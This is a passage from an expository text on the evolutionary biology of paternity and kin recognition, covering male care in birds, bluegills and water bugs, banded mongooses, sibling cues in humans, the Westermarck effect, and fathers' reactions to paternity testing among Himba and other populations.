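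Suppose he can't. In 70% of broods a male fathers 90% of the young, and in the other 30% he fathers only 20%. If nothing distinguishes the good broods from the bad ones, he can only treat them all alike, and what matters is his average share:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The male's average share of paternity, 0.69, is above 0.4, so selection favours caring for every brood. He gains an average of 2 × 0.69 − 0.8 = 0.58 young per brood, even though he loses 0.4 on each bad one. A male who could recognise the bad broods and desert them would average 0.70. If 80% of broods were bad, the average share would be 0.34, and a male who couldn't tell which were bad would do better to desert them all, including those that were almost entirely his.

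Selection can therefore adjust care to the usual level of paternity in a species without any male detecting anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sex differences in avian parental care patterns vary across the breeding cycle*, found that male birds tended to do less of the nest-building, incubation and feeding in species with more cuckoldry. Such selection may be part of the reason. The cause could also run the other way, if females whose mates provide little care have less to lose by mating with others.

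Now give the male some imperfect evidence. Suppose he sees a rival near his mate in 80% of the cases that lead to bad broods, and in 20% of those that lead to good ones. Bad broods are again 30% of the total. Out of 100 broods, he sees a rival before 24 bad ones and 14 good ones, so his expected share after seeing one is

(24 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.9) / 38 = 0.46.

The sighting has cut his expected share from 0.69 to 0.46, but he should still care for the brood. *Confidence of paternity and male parental care*, by Whittingham, Dunn and Robertson, tests the prediction that males of many monogamous birds will not reduce their care until their confidence of paternity is very low. This example fits that prediction.

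With a small change in conditions, the same sighting should lead him to desert. If care meant losing one future offspring instead of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.5, above his expected share. If the loss stayed at 0.8 but 40% of broods were bad, his expected share after seeing a rival would drop to 0.39, below the threshold. Griffin and colleagues reported this pattern, with the strongest responses where care greatly reduces future reproduction and cuckoldry is common.

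The calculation assumes that a male can expect higher paternity in a later brood. Suppose the 0.8 comes from one more chick that he could raise later, with an 80% chance of being its father. If he instead fathered the same share *p* of every brood, deserting would gain him an average of *p* chicks and staying would gain him 2*p*, so he should stay however small *p* was. Low paternity favours desertion only if it is lower than he can expect next time, so selection for adjusting care is weak when a male's paternity varies little between broods.

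### Too little information, or too little to gain?

A male that keeps caring for another male's young may lack information, or he may have it and do better by ignoring it. Lack of information is the more likely reason why male birds do not pick out their own chicks within a brood. Lukas (2013), in *Caring for Offspring in a World of Cheats*, cites a 1996 paper by Bart Kempenaers and Ben Sheldon for the view that males fail to do this probably because few cues directly reflect relatedness. Many animals recognise relatives by familiarity. Long-tailed tits, for instance, learn the calls of the birds they grew up with. But chicks in one nest are all equally familiar to the male that feeds them, whoever their father is.

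The bluegill experiments show how much a male's care can depend on having a usable cue. A male treats foreign eggs as his own, but within days he defends the fry less if they don't smell like his. The value of the brood does not explain why he starts to discriminate at that point.

For whole broods, the balance of costs and benefits seems to matter more. The best evidence again comes from bluegills, because it compares males of one species with the same sense of smell. *Temporal variation in decisions about parental care in bluegill Lepomis macrochirus* reports that males that nested in mid-season reduced their defence after an egg swap, but males that nested early did not. Early males are in better condition and seem to lose no future breeding by giving care, so they have little to gain by reducing it. They may also usually have higher paternity, which would give them more reason to discount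 a sign that the eggs are not theirs.

The Hungarian flycatchers may also have had little to gain from responding to infidelity, even if they had good evidence of it. On average, cuckolded males had fathered 65% of the chicks in their original broods, so feeding those broods less would mostly have harmed their own young.

Caring for another male's young may sometimes benefit the carer. Male giant water bugs carry eggs on their backs until they hatch. In *Reproductive Strategies in Paternal Care and Remarkably Low Paternity Level*, Suzuki, Ohba and Tojo (2025) let 20 pairs mate freely and found that males had fathered an average of only 65.1% of the eggs they carried, and as little as 10% in one case. They suggest that carrying eggs may attract more females, regardless of which male fertilised them. If so, a male that could identify other males' eggs might still do best to keep them.

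The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because selection improves a male's ability to detect cuckoldry only if he gains by acting on what he detects. If nearly every brood in a species is worth feeding, males will tend to be unable to detect cuckoldry. Griffin and colleagues make this point about species with little cuckoldry. They also argue that poor cues alone cannot explain the null results, because males in most species respond to some extent.

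### Does a father's care target paternity?

On the swap test, care follows the cues rather than actual paternity. House sparrows fed other birds' chicks as hard as their own, and a mouse's treatment of pups depends on a count that began before they were born. Bluegills neglected their own eggs because of rivals that had fertilised none of them. Once the eggs had hatched, however, bluegills did respond to a real change in paternity, which shows they had information about it by then.

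The bluegill comes closest to passing the news test. A male that has seen rivals guards his eggs less, then guards the fry normally once they smell like his own. He could be updating an internal estimate of paternity, or following two separate rules, one that responds to rivals while there are eggs and another that responds to smell once there are fry. An experiment could distinguish these by swapping enough eggs to make the smell ambiguous and showing rivals at only some nests. Males that combine the two kinds of evidence would guard the fry less where they had seen rivals, while males that use only smell after hatching would guard them equally at all nests.

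None of these studies included a true search test. Many males put effort into watching over a fertile mate, but guarding her also prevents cuckoldry, so it would be worth the effort even if the male learned nothing from it. As with the jewel beetles, the counterfeit test isn't possible here.

Most of these fathers therefore seem to respond to cues, most clearly the mouse, though the bluegill may use an estimate of paternity. Even if he does, paternity need not be his goal. The estimate could change how fiercely he guards whatever is in his nest, just as a rat's sodium level changes how much it wants the taste of salt.

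## Recognising kin without seeing genes

A male bluegill that compares the smell of fry with his own is using *phenotype matching*. An animal using this method compares another's smell, voice or appearance with its own, or with what it remembers of the relatives it grew up with, so it can recognise relatives it has never met. Most social birds seem to use simpler methods, and *Kith or Kin?* (2020), a review of the research on them, describes two. A bird can use location and treat whatever it finds in its nest as kin, as reed warblers do, or it can use association and treat as kin the birds it knew at a certain stage of its life. Location stops working when the young leave the nest, but a bird that has learned its siblings' voices can still recognise them as an adult.

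In principle, recognition could be entirely genetic. What Dawkins called a "greenbeard" gene would give its bearers both a visible marker and a tendency to help others that have it. But such markers tend to become useless. Animals with a common marker meet more matches than animals with a rare one, so they get more help and leave more young, which makes the marker even more common. Once nearly every animal has it, it no longer separates kin from strangers. *Kith or Kin?* finds no convincing case among birds that breed cooperatively, and names a slime mould and a fire ant as the clear exceptions elsewhere. Phenotype matching has the same weakness if it relies on inherited features. Smell may partly avoid the problem, because immune-system genes may influence it, and rare versions of those genes may protect against parasites, which would keep a population varied.

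### Moving young between families

Animals that grow up together are usually kin, so watching them rarely shows whether they respond to their shared upbringing or to their kinship. *Cross-fostering*, in which researchers move young into an unrelated family, separates the two. *Cross-fostering as a means to study kin recognition* (Mateo and Holmes, 2004) describes three designs for such experiments.

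Long-tailed tits tell kin from non-kin by individual features of their contact calls, and *Learned kin recognition cues in a social bird* (Sharp, McGowan and colleagues, 2005) showed experimentally that each bird learns its calls in the nest from the adults that feed it. Tits raised by a foster family later helped at the nests of their foster siblings. Female Seychelles warblers similarly help the females that fed them as nestlings, even when other birds are closer relatives. They do not extend this to the males that fed them, which makes sense because those males are often not their fathers.

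Long-tailed tits also make mistakes outside experiments. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (Morinay, Woodward and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 years of research on them. Of 181 helpers, 57% assisted a pair that included a parent, child or sibling, but 30% assisted pairs they were not related to, and nobody has found any benefit to the helper from this. The calls of those unrelated breeders resembled the helper's own as closely as relatives' calls did, so these look like cases of mistaken identity. However, helpers bring food more often to broods they are more closely related to, even though their effort doesn't depend on how similar the calls are, so they must be using some other cue, perhaps smell.

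Choosing a mate raises the same problem, because inbreeding harms offspring. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* describes an experiment that varied whether paired males and females were related and whether they had grown up together. No female paired with a familiar male had a litter, while every female paired with an unfamiliar male had at least one. Females paired with an unfamiliar male had as many pups whether or not he was related to them.

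Some animals pass a swap test of this kind. Belding's ground squirrels seem to use both association and phenotype matching. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Holmes and Sherman in which related rodents adjusted how friendly or hostile they were to each other even when raised apart. *Odor-Based Recognition of Familiar and Related Conspecifics* (Coffin, Watters and Mateo, 2011) reports that Humboldt penguins can distinguish the smell of relatives they have never met from that of unrelated strangers, and that they preferred the unrelated birds' smell. Whether fostered animals pass can depend on when researchers move them. *Zebra Finch chicks recognise parental scent* reports that chicks recognise their genetic mother's smell even after hatching in another bird's nest, so some learning may happen inside the egg.

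### Mongooses that can't tell which pups are theirs

In groups of banded mongooses in Uganda, about five females typically give birth on the same morning in one underground den. The females suckle all the pups without apparent discrimination. After a month the pups come out, and each pairs up with an adult "escort", which feeds and protects it until it is about 90 days old. Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021), in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, argue that because the pups are all born on the same day, the adults have no usable cue to which pups are whose.

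Researchers tested what mothers do in this situation by feeding some of them extra to make them unequal. In seven groups, they gave half of the pregnant females 50 grams of cooked egg a day. The fed females had heavier pups, at an estimated 165 grams compared with 142 grams for the unfed females' pups. The fed mothers later did more escorting than the unfed mothers, and gave the extra care to the unfed mothers' pups instead of their own. The smaller pups caught up within 90 days and survived just as well.

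The researchers explain this with a model of two unrelated mothers who have one pup each. If neither knows which pup is hers, each pup counts for half in her expected success. In one of their examples, a pup's survival is *t*(1 − *t*/2), where *t* is its size at birth plus the care it gets afterwards. A mother who gives care *y* loses *ky*² of her future success, with *k* = 0.5 for a mother in good condition and 1.5 for one in poor condition. One pup starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The amount of care that is best for a mother works out at

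*y* = (1 − starting size) / (4*k* + 1).

Both mothers do better if the stronger one raises the smaller pup. Both pups then end up at 0.4, and the mothers' expected success is 0.275 for the stronger and 0.305 for the weaker. If the stronger mother takes the larger pup instead, the pups end up at about 0.53 and 0.23, and the mothers' expected success falls to 0.270 and 0.272. When the mothers and pups are more alike, each mother does better with the larger pup. In litters without extra feeding, the larger pups do get more escorting.

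Kinship between the mothers is an unlikely explanation. In the model, mothers who knew their own pups would swap only if their relatedness to each other was about 0.7 or more, but the median between females in these groups is 0.24. *Biased escorts* likewise attributes the general pattern of escorting to the sex of the pup, not to relatedness.

None of this shows that a mother mongoose would be content with another female's pup if she knew it wasn't hers. Females kill other females' pups when births are not synchronised, or when researchers have given some females contraceptives. Timing is then a cue that the pups can't be theirs. A female could respond to it by following a simple rule about pups that appear when she has not given birth, much as a male mouse responds to a count of days.

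### Two cues to a human sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides expected people to have inherited a sensitivity to two such cues. For most of human history, a child who saw its mother nursing a newborn could be almost certain that the baby was a sibling. The researchers call this cue maternal perinatal association, shortened here to "the newborn cue". The younger of two siblings cannot use it, because they were not yet born when their mother nursed the elder. For younger siblings, the researchers proposed a second cue, the total number of years two children live together while their parents look after them. Hunter-gatherer bands often split up and merge again, but children stay with their parents, so the children who spend longest together tend to be the most closely related.

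Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people, mostly young adults. One group reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Others rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. Another group ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including consensual sex and marriage between an unnamed brother and sister. The table shows the correlation between years of living together and each of these measures.

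| Measure | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and kidney donation | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years of living together mattered only for people without the newborn cue. People with the cue were strongly inclined to help however long they had lived with the sibling, while those without it took about 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. The difference between the columns is statistically clear for every measure except moral opposition, which had only 74 respondents.

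Elder siblings can have both cues, so their behaviour can show which has more influence. Among 128 pairs, help for a younger sibling correlated at 0.32 with the newborn cue and at 0.24 with years of living together. But the two cues also correlated with each other, at 0.66. If only the newborn cue affected helping, years of living together would still correlate with helping at about 0.32 × 0.66 = 0.21, which is nearly all of the observed 0.24. When the researchers controlled for the newborn cue, the correlation between years together and helping fell to 0.04. The newborn cue still correlated with helping at 0.22 when they controlled for years together.

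This pattern is the main evidence for the kinship index. Helping a brother and being repelled by the idea of sex with him are different motives, yet the same cues affect both in the same way. If each cue fed into the motives separately, the researchers argue, their effects should add up. Instead, the newborn cue cancels the effect of years lived together, which suggests that the brain first combines the cues into a single estimate. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since each motive could have its own rule for ignoring those years when the newborn cue is present.

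The data have other weaknesses. Nobody checked whether the participants had watched their mothers with a newborn. The survey counted the cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother, so the measure includes a belief about kinship. The two conditions together predicted helping better than either alone. But the cue was absent for only 26 of the 128 younger siblings, nearly all of them step-siblings or half-siblings through the father, whose families may have differed in many other ways.

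Among people without the newborn cue, moral opposition to incest rose with the years they had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. This makes a general effect of family life less likely, because if stable or traditional homes produced stricter morals, the sibling's sex should have made no difference.

### Could a child learn who counts as kin?

Lieberman and colleagues argue that nobody could learn these cues from experience. To discover that living together predicts relatedness, a child would have to compare how long it had lived with various people with how closely it was related to them. But relatedness is what the child is trying to find out, and no bodily signal will later correct a wrong guess, as illness does for a rat that eats bad food. They conclude that the core cues must be part of the system's inherited design.

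The argument shows that the first cue must be innate, but not that every cue must be, because an animal can use one cue to learn others. A long-tailed tit that inherits only a readiness to learn from whoever feeds it in the nest can learn calls that no ancestor ever heard. Similarly, a person who inherited only the newborn cue could learn that siblings tend to share a home, a surname or the shape of a nose.

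Human adults, unlike tits, also tell children who their brothers and sisters are. A child could use these statements to learn which cues go with kinship. If so, the statements should override the cues whenever the two conflict, and researchers can test this.

People might also learn from the consequences of inbreeding. A community that knew nothing about relatedness might notice that couples who grew up together have sickly children, and forbid such marriages. This could explain a taboo, but it is harder to see how it could explain differences between people who grew up with the same taboo. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* points out, for example, that younger siblings who spent less time with an elder one feel less disgust.

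Helping may not require any kin cue. Children who live together for years have more chances to become fond of each other and to return favours. That could produce the correlation of 0.41 among younger siblings, though it doesn't explain why years of living together stop mattering when the newborn cue is present.

### When the cues and the belief disagree

Most people have been told how they are related to their siblings, so researchers can ask whether people's feelings follow what they believe or how they grew up. Lieberman and colleagues report that years of living together predicted their measures better than beliefs did. The evidence supports this for younger siblings' sexual aversion. Years of living together still predicted all three measures of aversion when belief was held constant, with correlations of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17, while belief predicted none of them when years were held constant.

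Helping showed the opposite pattern. Belief predicted how much people helped an elder sibling even after the researchers controlled for years (0.29), while the effect of years after controlling for belief was small and uncertain (0.12). This result appears only in the paper's supplement, and it limits the general claim. It is also hard to reconcile with a single index, because if one estimate of kinship controlled both motives, a belief that changed the estimate should affect both. Belief more likely influences helping in some other way, such as through a sense of what one owes a sibling.

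Step-siblings and adoptive siblings allow something close to a counterfeit test, because people can grow up with them for years while knowing they are not genetic kin. Among people with an elder step-sibling or adoptive sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped them more (a correlation of 0.38) and felt more disgust at the idea of sex with them (0.47). The researchers conclude that the cues override belief when the two conflict. But the helping result comes from 22 pairs and the disgust result from 16, and both are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The comparison also does not show whether people help a step-sibling less than a full sibling they have lived with for just as long.

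This only approximates the news test, because none of the participants received any news. Belief correlated closely with years of living together (0.64 to 0.71), and the beliefs were nearly always true. The analysis therefore can't fully separate belief from actual relatedness, or either of these from years of living together.

A Finnish survey gives beliefs a larger role. Antfolk, Lieberman and colleagues (2018), in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, named two possible sexual pairings among a person's real relatives, some of which included the person, and asked which they would more want to avoid. They estimated the genetic cost of each pairing as

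δ(*r*₁ + *r*₂),

where δ is the harm to a child of that pairing, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the respondent's relatedness to the two partners. Taking δ as 0.3 for full siblings, a pairing between the respondent and a sibling costs 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, and one between two of the respondent's siblings costs 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.30.

The difference in cost between two named pairings correctly classified 83.6% of 27,364 choices by 2,353 people. In another analysis of 2,323 choices between pairings with equal costs, a model using people's stated certainty about their relatives correctly classified 87.7%. So people use their beliefs about kinship when they compare such pairings, but they may have been reasoning from a family tree or their culture's norms. These choices don't show whether a belief can create or remove the aversion a person feels towards someone they grew up with.

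### Marriages between people raised together

The customs of raising unrelated children together in Taiwan and Israel produced a stronger conflict between cue and belief than any survey could. In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other, now called the Westermarck effect. In a Taiwanese "minor marriage", a family adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. Everyone knew they were unrelated, and custom encouraged the match. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples. On Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up in small peer groups, Joseph Shepher found that members of the same group rarely married each other.

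These counterfeit tests are evidence against a motive aimed at kinship, since knowing that a partner was unrelated did not restore normal attraction. But Wolf and Shepher had to infer attraction from records of marriages, births and divorces. A woman whose parents had given her away as a child might have been unhappy in her marriage for other reasons, and kibbutz members might have had more appealing partners elsewhere.

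Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on a particular age. Shepher pointed to the first six years, based on 14 marriages within peer groups. In eight of them, the couple had joined the same group only after the age of six. Luo (2011) observes in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* that the same records could equally support the first three years, since 12 of the 14 couples had come together after the age of three. Wolf also chose the first three years, because fertility in minor marriages rose with the bride's age at adoption and then levelled off. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together generally predicted aversion better than the age at which people began living together. They acknowledge that the two were too closely linked in their sample to separate with certainty.

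Luo looked for a sensitive period among 322 Chinese students whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. Among 75 men without the newborn cue, those within three years of their sister's age were more averse to a story about sibling incest, averaging 9.85 against 7.15 for the rest. The difference remained after Luo controlled for years lived together. Luo found no such difference among women, or among men who had the newborn cue. This matched Luo's prediction, but age gaps are an indirect measure. A boy whose sister is five years older has usually lived with her throughout his first three years, so the result can't show that those years matter for him. At most it suggests that being small at the same time matters.

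### Full, half and step-siblings

In blended families, children may grow up with step-siblings and apart from full or half-siblings, so researchers can study the effects of relatedness and upbringing separately. Gyuris and colleagues asked 196 people about their childhood relationships with full, half and step-siblings. More closely related siblings had better relationships only if they had lived apart and met once a month or less. Among those who had lived together or met every week, relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship, though full siblings remembered more conflict.

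This fits the idea that living together has its effect whether or not the children are kin. But the sample included very few step-siblings who had shared a home, so the comparison was mostly between full siblings and half-siblings with the same mother, and both would often have had the newborn cue as well. Gyuris and colleagues describe a study of a polygynous Mormon community, where children could have the same father but different mothers. Parents expected children to treat all their father's children alike, but as adults the children felt closer to their full siblings and gave them more help. The newborn cue could explain this, since each child would have seen its own mother nurse only some of the babies. The children could also have been influenced by knowing who their full siblings were, or by their mother encouraging them to stand by each other.

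The people who lived apart are harder to explain by cues, because they had shared little of their childhood. They may have felt closer to a full sibling than to a half-sibling partly because they knew who was a full sibling and who was a half-sibling. But a mother who keeps her children in touch would produce some of the same pattern.

### What sibling feelings respond to

Sexual aversion to siblings most likely targets the cues of a shared childhood, or an estimate of kinship based on a short, fixed list of those cues. It appears between people who know they are unrelated and can be absent between relatives. Antfolk and colleagues mention legal cases in which a brother and sister who grew up apart later had children together. Such cases can't show how common the attraction is, but they would be expected if the aversion depends on upbringing.

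It is less clear whether the desire to help a sibling targets kinship itself. Living together increases the desire even between people who aren't related, but beliefs about kinship seem to have a separate effect. That effect could come from caring about relatedness or from accepting a family duty. Studying people who privately learn, as adults, that a brother they grew up with is only a half-brother would distinguish these explanations. If they care about relatedness, they should become less willing to give him a kidney, even though nobody else would know why.

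## Human fathers who are told, or could find out, whose child it is

A man can learn from a laboratory report that a child he has raised is not biologically his. The child looks and sounds the same as it did the day before, so if his feelings change, they are responding to what he now believes. A DNA test is cheap and needs only a hair or a mouth swab, so a man who wants to know can usually find out. Human fathers are the only case in this area that allows both the news test and the search test on a fact that strongly affects how many descendants a man leaves.

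The difficulty is that a man who learns that a child is not his usually learns at the same time that his partner slept with someone else, and perhaps that she lied about it for years. Money may also be at stake. *False Blood, Real Bonds* (2026) discusses a South African case in which a man sought damages from his former wife after discovering that he had supported another man's child.

### A mix-up at the baby laboratory

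Bertamini and Lyons (2015), in *How Men and Women Respond to Hypothetical Parental Discovery*, used a science-fiction story with no unfaithful partner. In the year 2100, a disaster has left only people of the reader's own sex alive, and babies grow in laboratory pods from stored eggs and sperm. The reader chooses a donor and receives a baby, but the laboratory calls the same day to admit that it mixed up some samples. In one version, the baby does not carry the reader's genes. In the other, it does, but the other parent is an unknown donor instead of the chosen one.

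The 1,007 participants (343 men and 664 women) each read one version and answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the range of average answers across single men, partnered men, single women and partnered women, and the last column shows the overall difference between the two versions in standard deviations.

| Question | Baby not related to reader | Wrong donor | Difference |
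|---|---|---|---|
| How upsetting is it? | 7.0–8.3 | 5.6–6.4 | 0.67 |
| How much would it affect your relationship with the child? | 4.0–4.6 | 2.5–3.2 | 0.59 |
| How angry would you be with the laboratory? | 7.9–8.8 | 7.2–7.5 | 0.40 |
| How likely are you to keep the baby? | 7.6–8.2 | 7.7–9.2 | 0.40 |

People minded more when the missing genes were their own, but their willingness to keep the baby stayed near 8 out of 10.

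The gap between the two versions was not significantly wider for men than for women (*p* = 0.62 for the interaction between version and sex). A wider gap for men would be expected if they had evolved a special defence against raising other men's children. Women were 0.28 standard deviations more upset than men by both versions, and slightly more willing to keep the baby.

A woman who gives birth can be practically certain that the baby is hers, so women have had little chance to evolve a response to news that it isn't. A gap of similar size in both sexes therefore suggests a common source. One possibility, which Bertamini and Lyons call the egocentric hypothesis, is that people favour a child with their genes because they favour whatever is connected with themselves, even their own names. Bertamini and Lyons also point out that women can have fewer children than men, so raising an unrelated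 child uses up more of a woman's reproductive life. That might have made women sensitive to relatedness for a different reason.

The story is a limited test because it involves no rival and no infidelity, which a male defence against cuckoldry would presumably respond to. The participants were also predicting how they would feel about a baby they had supposedly had for less than a day. Their answers are some evidence of what people want in a child, but little evidence of how a father would react after loving one for ten years.

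### When the news is real

Zhang (2018), in *When a DNA test uncovers an ugly family secret*, interviewed a man called Chris who found out his teenage daughter was the result of his wife's affair. He filed for divorce two and a half weeks later. His first impulse was to reject the girl too, because he had always told himself he would not raise another man's child from an affair. His mother told him the girl was innocent, and he came to see the girl as his daughter again.

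Other men react differently. Turney (2006), in *Paternity testing and the biological determination of fatherhood*, studied men who had taken a test or were unsure of their paternity, and concluded that biology mattered to them but did not always settle what to do about their existing ties. According to Kissane, in *Men not ready for paternity test grief*, Turney interviewed 64 people in all. Most of the men who had sought a test themselves and found that the child was not theirs felt they were no longer fathers in any sense, though many grieved over the separation. One man who had tested in secret lost all contact when his former wife found out, but he still thought of the girl as his daughter.

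These men are a poor sample of fathers in general. A man who arranges a test usually has doubts already, and may want to avoid paying for the child. Some told Turney that they couldn't separate their anger at the mother from their feelings about the child. *False Blood, Real Bonds*, which draws on court cases and earlier research, argues that deception is the main injury, because the man has based part of his life on a false belief.

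Deception could account for much of the anger, but it can't explain the laboratory story, where the mistake was honest and people still minded more about their own genes than about the donor's. It also doesn't easily explain the reactions of another group in Turney's research, men who discovered years later that a woman had become pregnant by them and never told them. One was angry that she had kept it from him, but he was also sad to have "missed out on my son's life". He had no memories of the boy to be attached to, and the only change was that he now believed the boy existed and was his.

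### Doubt among men in Albuquerque

Few men learn for certain whether a child is theirs, but many more have some level of confidence. *Demographic Correlates of Paternity Confidence and Pregnancy Outcomes Among Albuquerque Men* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2006) analyzes interviews in which men in New Mexico said whether they were certain they had fathered each of 3,360 pregnancies. The men expressed doubt about 1.5% of the pregnancies and declined to answer for another 3%. Doubt was more common when the couple was unmarried or the pregnancy was unplanned.

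A later analysis of the same interviews, *Confidence of paternity, divorce, and investment in children by Albuquerque men* (2007), found that couples separated at 4.9 times the usual rate if the man doubted the child was his. Fewer than half of these couples were still together when the child was four, compared with about 90% of the others. Men also spent less time in groups that included a child they had doubts about and were less likely to help extensively with the child's schooling, but they spent as much time alone with the child as other fathers did.

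The separation estimate is adjusted for marriage, income, education and several other differences, but it rests on only 32 children whose fathers had doubts. The men were also recalling events that were sometimes decades old. A man who had been through a bitter separation might have begun to doubt afterwards that the child was his, and one who suspected an affair had reason to leave regardless of who the father was. The effects on time and schooling are harder to attribute to separation because the analysis controlled for it. However, the interviews can't show whether a man's doubts caused him to withdraw or whether an already weak relationship caused both.

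### Why so few fathers take the test

In surveys published in 2024, interviewers visited 969 people in Germany and 1,002 in Spain and asked the men with children whether they had ever ordered a paternity test. About 4% in each country said they had. Estimated sales of tests in Germany are consistent with the German figure. The interviewers asked men without children to imagine that they were married and had a three-year-old, and 38% of the Germans and 33% of the Spaniards said they would order a test. Most of the men who would order a test said they would not tell their wives.

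The researchers explain the low rate among fathers by anticipated regret, since a father might regret the test whatever it showed. If the child is not his, he has to live with knowing it, and his family may break up. If the child is his, he may have insulted his partner for nothing. A childless man is further from either outcome and may find the regret harder to imagine.

This explanation predicts that cautious men will be less inclined to test. In questions about gambles, 85% of the risk-averse answers came from men who did not want to know, compared with 79% of the risk-seeking answers. Across four kinds of optional insurance, 86% of the men who held a policy did not want to know, compared with 77% of those without one. Both comparisons combined fathers with childless men. The researchers report consistent results in the two groups, but if fathers buy more insurance, that would widen the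 insurance gap.

A simpler explanation is that most fathers are already confident. A man can trust his own partner even if he thinks mistaken paternity is common in other families. The Germans guessed that it affected about 10% of fathers and the Spaniards about 20%, so the researchers reject the idea that men think it is too rare to worry about. Confident men are usually right. Anderson and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies in which the median rate of non-paternity was 1.9% among men who were probably confident and 29.8% among men who were disputing paternity.

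A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the child is not his, *B* what he would gain by finding that out, and *C* the harm that testing would do if the child is his after all. Testing is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

For a man whose doubts match the lower rate, 1.9%, to have good reason to test, *B* would have to be about 52 times as large as *C*, compared with only 2.4 times as large at 29.8%. So a father could care a great deal about paternity and still have no good reason to test.

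Asking for a paternity test can do considerable harm. Among mothers, 13% in Germany and 25% in Spain said they would refuse or threaten to leave if their husbands asked for one. Another 30% in each country said they would agree but feel offended. A secret test avoids the argument if nobody finds out, but it is illegal in Germany.

Comparing what childless men predict with what fathers have done is also risky. An imagined wife has had no chance to earn a man's trust, and a man who distrusts his partner may be less likely to have children with her. Some of the 38% might lose interest in testing once they had a real three-year-old. Still, most of them would test in secret, which suggests that they want the answer for themselves and are not trying to impress anyone.

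The low rate of testing is therefore weak evidence that men don't care about biological fatherhood. A man has no reason to dread an answer that doesn't matter to him, but he may dread it for different reasons. Refusing a test can protect the child and the marriage. It can also protect his belief that he is the father without making that belief more likely to be true, as we would expect if he valued the belief itself.

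### Himba men who already know

Among the Himba, cattle herders in northern Namibia, men often know that a child is not theirs and are expected to act as its father anyway. *High rate of extrapair paternity in a human population* reports that men other than the husband had fathered 48% of the children in the study, and 70% of couples had at least one such child. The Himba have a word, *omoka*, for a child from an affair. There is little stigma, and the mother's husband is always the child's social father. This applies even to a man whose marriage was arranged in the bride's childhood and who never lived with her. If she has children before she marries again, he has obligations to them although he can be certain they are not his.

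Himba men judge paternity correctly about 73% of the time. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* (Scelza, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all their mistakes were claiming children who were not theirs, and that they almost never disowned children who were. When the researchers presented this result, people in the community said that the men had probably known the truth in many of these cases, and had claimed the children to make sure the researchers understood that these children "counted for them".

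The genetic study also came close to testing whether people would try to find out who fathered a child. The community had agreed with the researchers that nobody would receive individual results, and in the following years only one person asked for one. People may have been keeping to the agreement, or they may have felt they already knew.

Prall and Scelza (2020), in *Why men invest in non-biological offspring*, compared how Himba fathers treated omoka and other children. To classify the children, they relied mostly on the father's belief, and used the mother's or the grown child's word where they had no statement from him. They also asked 16 men about imaginary fathers who favoured their biological children. Nearly all said this was wrong, although many thought it was common. The possible penalties they named included gossip, shame, divorce and losing the child.

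Fathers showed no sign of favouritism in ways neighbours could easily see. They gave omoka children as much livestock as their other children, and paid as much brideprice (the animals a groom's family gives the bride's) when omoka sons married. Less visible decisions showed some bias. Families were more likely to send omoka sons, but not omoka daughters, to live in another household. Omoka daughters, but not sons, tended to weigh less than other children of their age and sex.

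Prall and Scelza suggest that men avoid bias where it would damage their reputations. One man told them that people listened to him more because he was generous, and that a chief owes his position to generosity. Another described a father who began to mistreat a girl once he realised she wasn't his, but who now "likes her again because she is hard-working."

The private bias is the most interesting result, because it suggests that paternity matters to some men even where by custom it should not, but it is also the least secure. The effect on weight was modest, and including paternity did not improve the model's predictions. Omoka girls may weigh less because they work harder to be accepted, not because their fathers feed them less. Mothers and other relatives may help decide where a boy lives. And if the men simply preferred their own children, it is odd that the bias affected sons in one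 respect and daughters in another. Prall and Scelza explain this difference by arguing that daughters are worth more to a household, since they work from an early age and bring in brideprice, so a father gains by keeping them.

### Children who look like their fathers

A man might also respond to a child's face. Several studies have found that men report warmer relationships with children they think resemble them, and say they do more for those children. But the warmth may partly explain why they see a resemblance. A father who spends a lot of time with a child has more chances to notice a familiar expression, and a man who believes he is the father may look for similarities. Most of these studies also rely on men's own accounts of how much they do.

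Experiments with altered photographs avoid part of this problem. Anderson and colleagues describe two in which men were more willing to invest in unknown children whose faces had been blended with their own. Women showed no such preference. A later experiment found no difference between the sexes, and Bertamini and Lyons mention another in which women showed the stronger preference. As with their laboratory story, the results may reflect a general liking for what resembles oneself.

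Resemblance can also serve as evidence of paternity. Among the Nyinba of Nepal, where a woman may have several husbands, parents look for resemblance in the child's face to decide which husband is the father when the timing doesn't settle the question. A DNA result could presumably overrule their conclusion. If resemblance still influenced a man who had already seen a reliable test, it would be acting as a cue in its own right.

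### Evolved motive, cultural rule or attachment to one's own

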